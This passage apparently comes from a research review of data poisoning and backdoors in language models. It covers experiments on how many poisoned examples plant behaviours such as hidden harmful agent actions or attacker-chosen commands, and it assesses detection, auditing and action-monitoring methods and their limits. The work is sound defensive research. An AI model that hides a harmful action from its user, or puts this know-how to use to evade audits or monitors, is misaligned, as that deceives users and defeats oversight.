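Later experiments support part of the finding. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. The backdoor made an agent, a model that acts through software tools, take a harmful extra action without mentioning it to the user. The model never learned this behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but often learned it from about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, though this behaviour required many more of them than the switch to German did. The number of ordinary examples varied only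 fourfold, so this is a much weaker test than the pretraining experiment of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

In many cases near the threshold, whether the backdoor worked depended on training randomness. In four runs that differed only in their random seed, the backdoor worked 23% of the time in one model and 99.7% of the time in another. The four training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

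Hu and colleagues used a process closer to how companies train models. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent ran that command at least once in 32 attempts.

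When 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned, the more effective of two triggers worked on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Larger models were therefore easier to poison, at least between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

But the attack became much weaker when Hu and colleagues used fewer poisoned documents. With the less effective trigger on the largest model, cutting the number from about 500,000 to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%, compared with 0% without the trigger. These figures come from single training runs. Still, 2,500 is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, so 250 is not enough for every behaviour. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.

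The corrupted share of the training data does seem to matter for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that randomly corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text, following an approximate power law in the corrupted share. A few hundred bad documents could therefore create a backdoor while barely affecting the model's overall quality.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4's training data is about 120 times the size of their largest dataset, so it is unknown whether a near-constant number of planted points would be enough for today's leading models.

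### Influence as a statistical test

A developer who suspects someone planted a particular behaviour can use data attribution to look for its source. One option is f-INE, Panda and colleagues' measure of how easily a statistical test could detect that an example was in the training data.

At intervals during a training run, f-INE takes one random batch of data that includes the suspect example and another that doesn't. It measures how well each batch's gradients match the gradient of a test question. This produces two lists of numbers, one with the example and one without. To remove trends unrelated to the example, the method subtracts the same kind of measurement taken on a second model.

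The method then chooses a cut-off and tries to tell from each number which list it came from. If α is the share of one list that falls on the wrong side and β is the share of the other, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the lists overlap so much that half of each is on the wrong side, μ is 0. If only 10% of each is, μ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. The method tries many cut-offs and keeps the largest value, positive or negative.

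Like TracIn, f-INE measures what an example does during training, so the presence of 49 similar examples doesn't reduce its score to zero.

To test it on poisoned data, Panda and colleagues added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples for teaching a language model to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the combined set. Negative answers rose by 40% on test questions about Biden and by 60% on those about abortion.

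When f-INE ranked the training examples by their influence on the Biden questions, the top 20% contained more than 60% of the slanted Biden examples. The top 20% of LESS's ranking, which uses average gradient similarity, contained 44%. Across all the training data, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less from one training run to another.

One of the slanted examples was a short story about Biden's childhood that ended with a few words of doubt about his ideals. LESS scored it 0.04 and f-INE scored it 2.64. For this story, the averages of the two lists were close, but one list contained some unusually strong matches that the other lacked. f-INE compares the whole lists, so it picks up matches that comparing averages would hide.

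The result is encouraging, but a reviewer would still have to read about 220 examples to find a little over 30 of the 50 slanted Biden examples. Those 50 made up nearly 5% of the data, compared with about one document in a million in the pretraining case. If f-INE worked equally well on the pretraining data, which nobody has shown, the top 20% would be 52 million documents.

### Which behaviour should the detector look for?

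Panda and colleagues knew which subjects to ask about. They gave f-INE ten two-choice questions on each subject to test whether the model had become more negative. The other influence methods also need a validation example or some other measure of the behaviour. A developer who asked about cooking would get a ranking of the examples that influenced answers about cooking, and the slanted political examples would probably not stand out.

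A hidden trigger makes the effect of planted examples harder to detect. Suppose a model gives slanted answers about Biden only when a question contains a particular phrase. Questions about Biden without that phrase would not reveal the slant, so the developer would need to know or guess both the subject and the trigger.

Some methods need less information. LAVA and KAIROS look for training data that differs from a clean validation set, though neither was reliably better than the other on planted data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs neither a clean set nor a description of the attack. It examines the gradient each example produces in the last layer, which turns the model's internal signals into words.

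This gradient is a table of numbers, and a standard calculation splits it into separate patterns, each with a strength. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 strongest patterns, divide each strength by the total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and compute

−(sum of pⱼ log pⱼ) ÷ log 16.

The score is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The paper argues that an ordinary example mainly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one also has to teach the model a link between the trigger and the response, and this spreads the gradient over more patterns. The method flags examples with high scores.

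In tests on four sets of questions and answers, the method caught all the poisoned examples, whether they made up 1% or 90% of the data. It also caught them all when Zhao and colleagues designed an attack to evade it. On datasets with no poisoned examples, it wrongly flagged between 0.06% and 10.6% of the data. The next table applies those rates to 260 million documents, assuming the method still caught all 250 poisoned ones.

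| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Number wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct | Cost of reading the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (best dataset) | 156,000 | 1 in 625 | $120,000 |
| 2.83% (average) | 7.4 million | 1 in 29,000 | $5.7 million |
| 10.64% (worst dataset) | 28 million | 1 in 111,000 | $22 million |

At the best rate, a developer could afford to have every flagged document read. The developer could also delete them all unread and lose little text, though this could remove unusual but good examples. But Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and in their main tests the poisoned answers all ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. An answer that suddenly turns into an advertisement may produce a much more distinctive gradient than a slanted story about someone's childhood.

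In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that planted data survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They say that even a defender who knows exactly how the data was placed cannot filter it out.

### Examining the model instead

Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the model after training. This is the only option for someone who downloads a finished model without its training data. But many auditing methods also require advance knowledge. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), existing defences assume that the auditor knows the form of the trigger, has the poisoned data, or has labelled examples of the behaviour.

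That paper's own method needs none of these. It trains a reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. These differences are concentrated on the hidden behaviour and related subjects, so the auditor can get a clue from ordinary prompts on those subjects. The method found both backdoors and censorship of particular topics.

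*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also assumes that the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but has the model from before fine-tuning for comparison. The comparison is difficult because any fine-tuning changes a model. A harmless model fine-tuned on text containing the trigger phrase also learns to recognise it, so a method can appear to have found a backdoor when it has found only a change that harmless fine-tuning also produces.

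*ToxScreen* (2026) tests whether auditors can recover the trigger itself. One method tries each phrase on a list of candidates and ranks them by how often they set off the behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it can do so only if the true trigger is on the list and the auditor can recognise the behaviour. Three other methods, which used gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the real one. They found other text that made the model misbehave, which could lead an auditor to think the search had succeeded.

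A developer can check each of an agent's actions before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that caught every harmful action in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. It worked without knowledge of the trigger, but the test repeated the same harmful action in different conversations, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. Such a monitor also leaves the backdoor in the model and the poisoned examples in the dataset, where they could affect the next model trained on it.

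If an audit recovers the trigger, a text search may be enough to find the poisoned documents. But the search can fail if the trigger never appears explicitly in the training data, as in work cited by Hu and colleagues.
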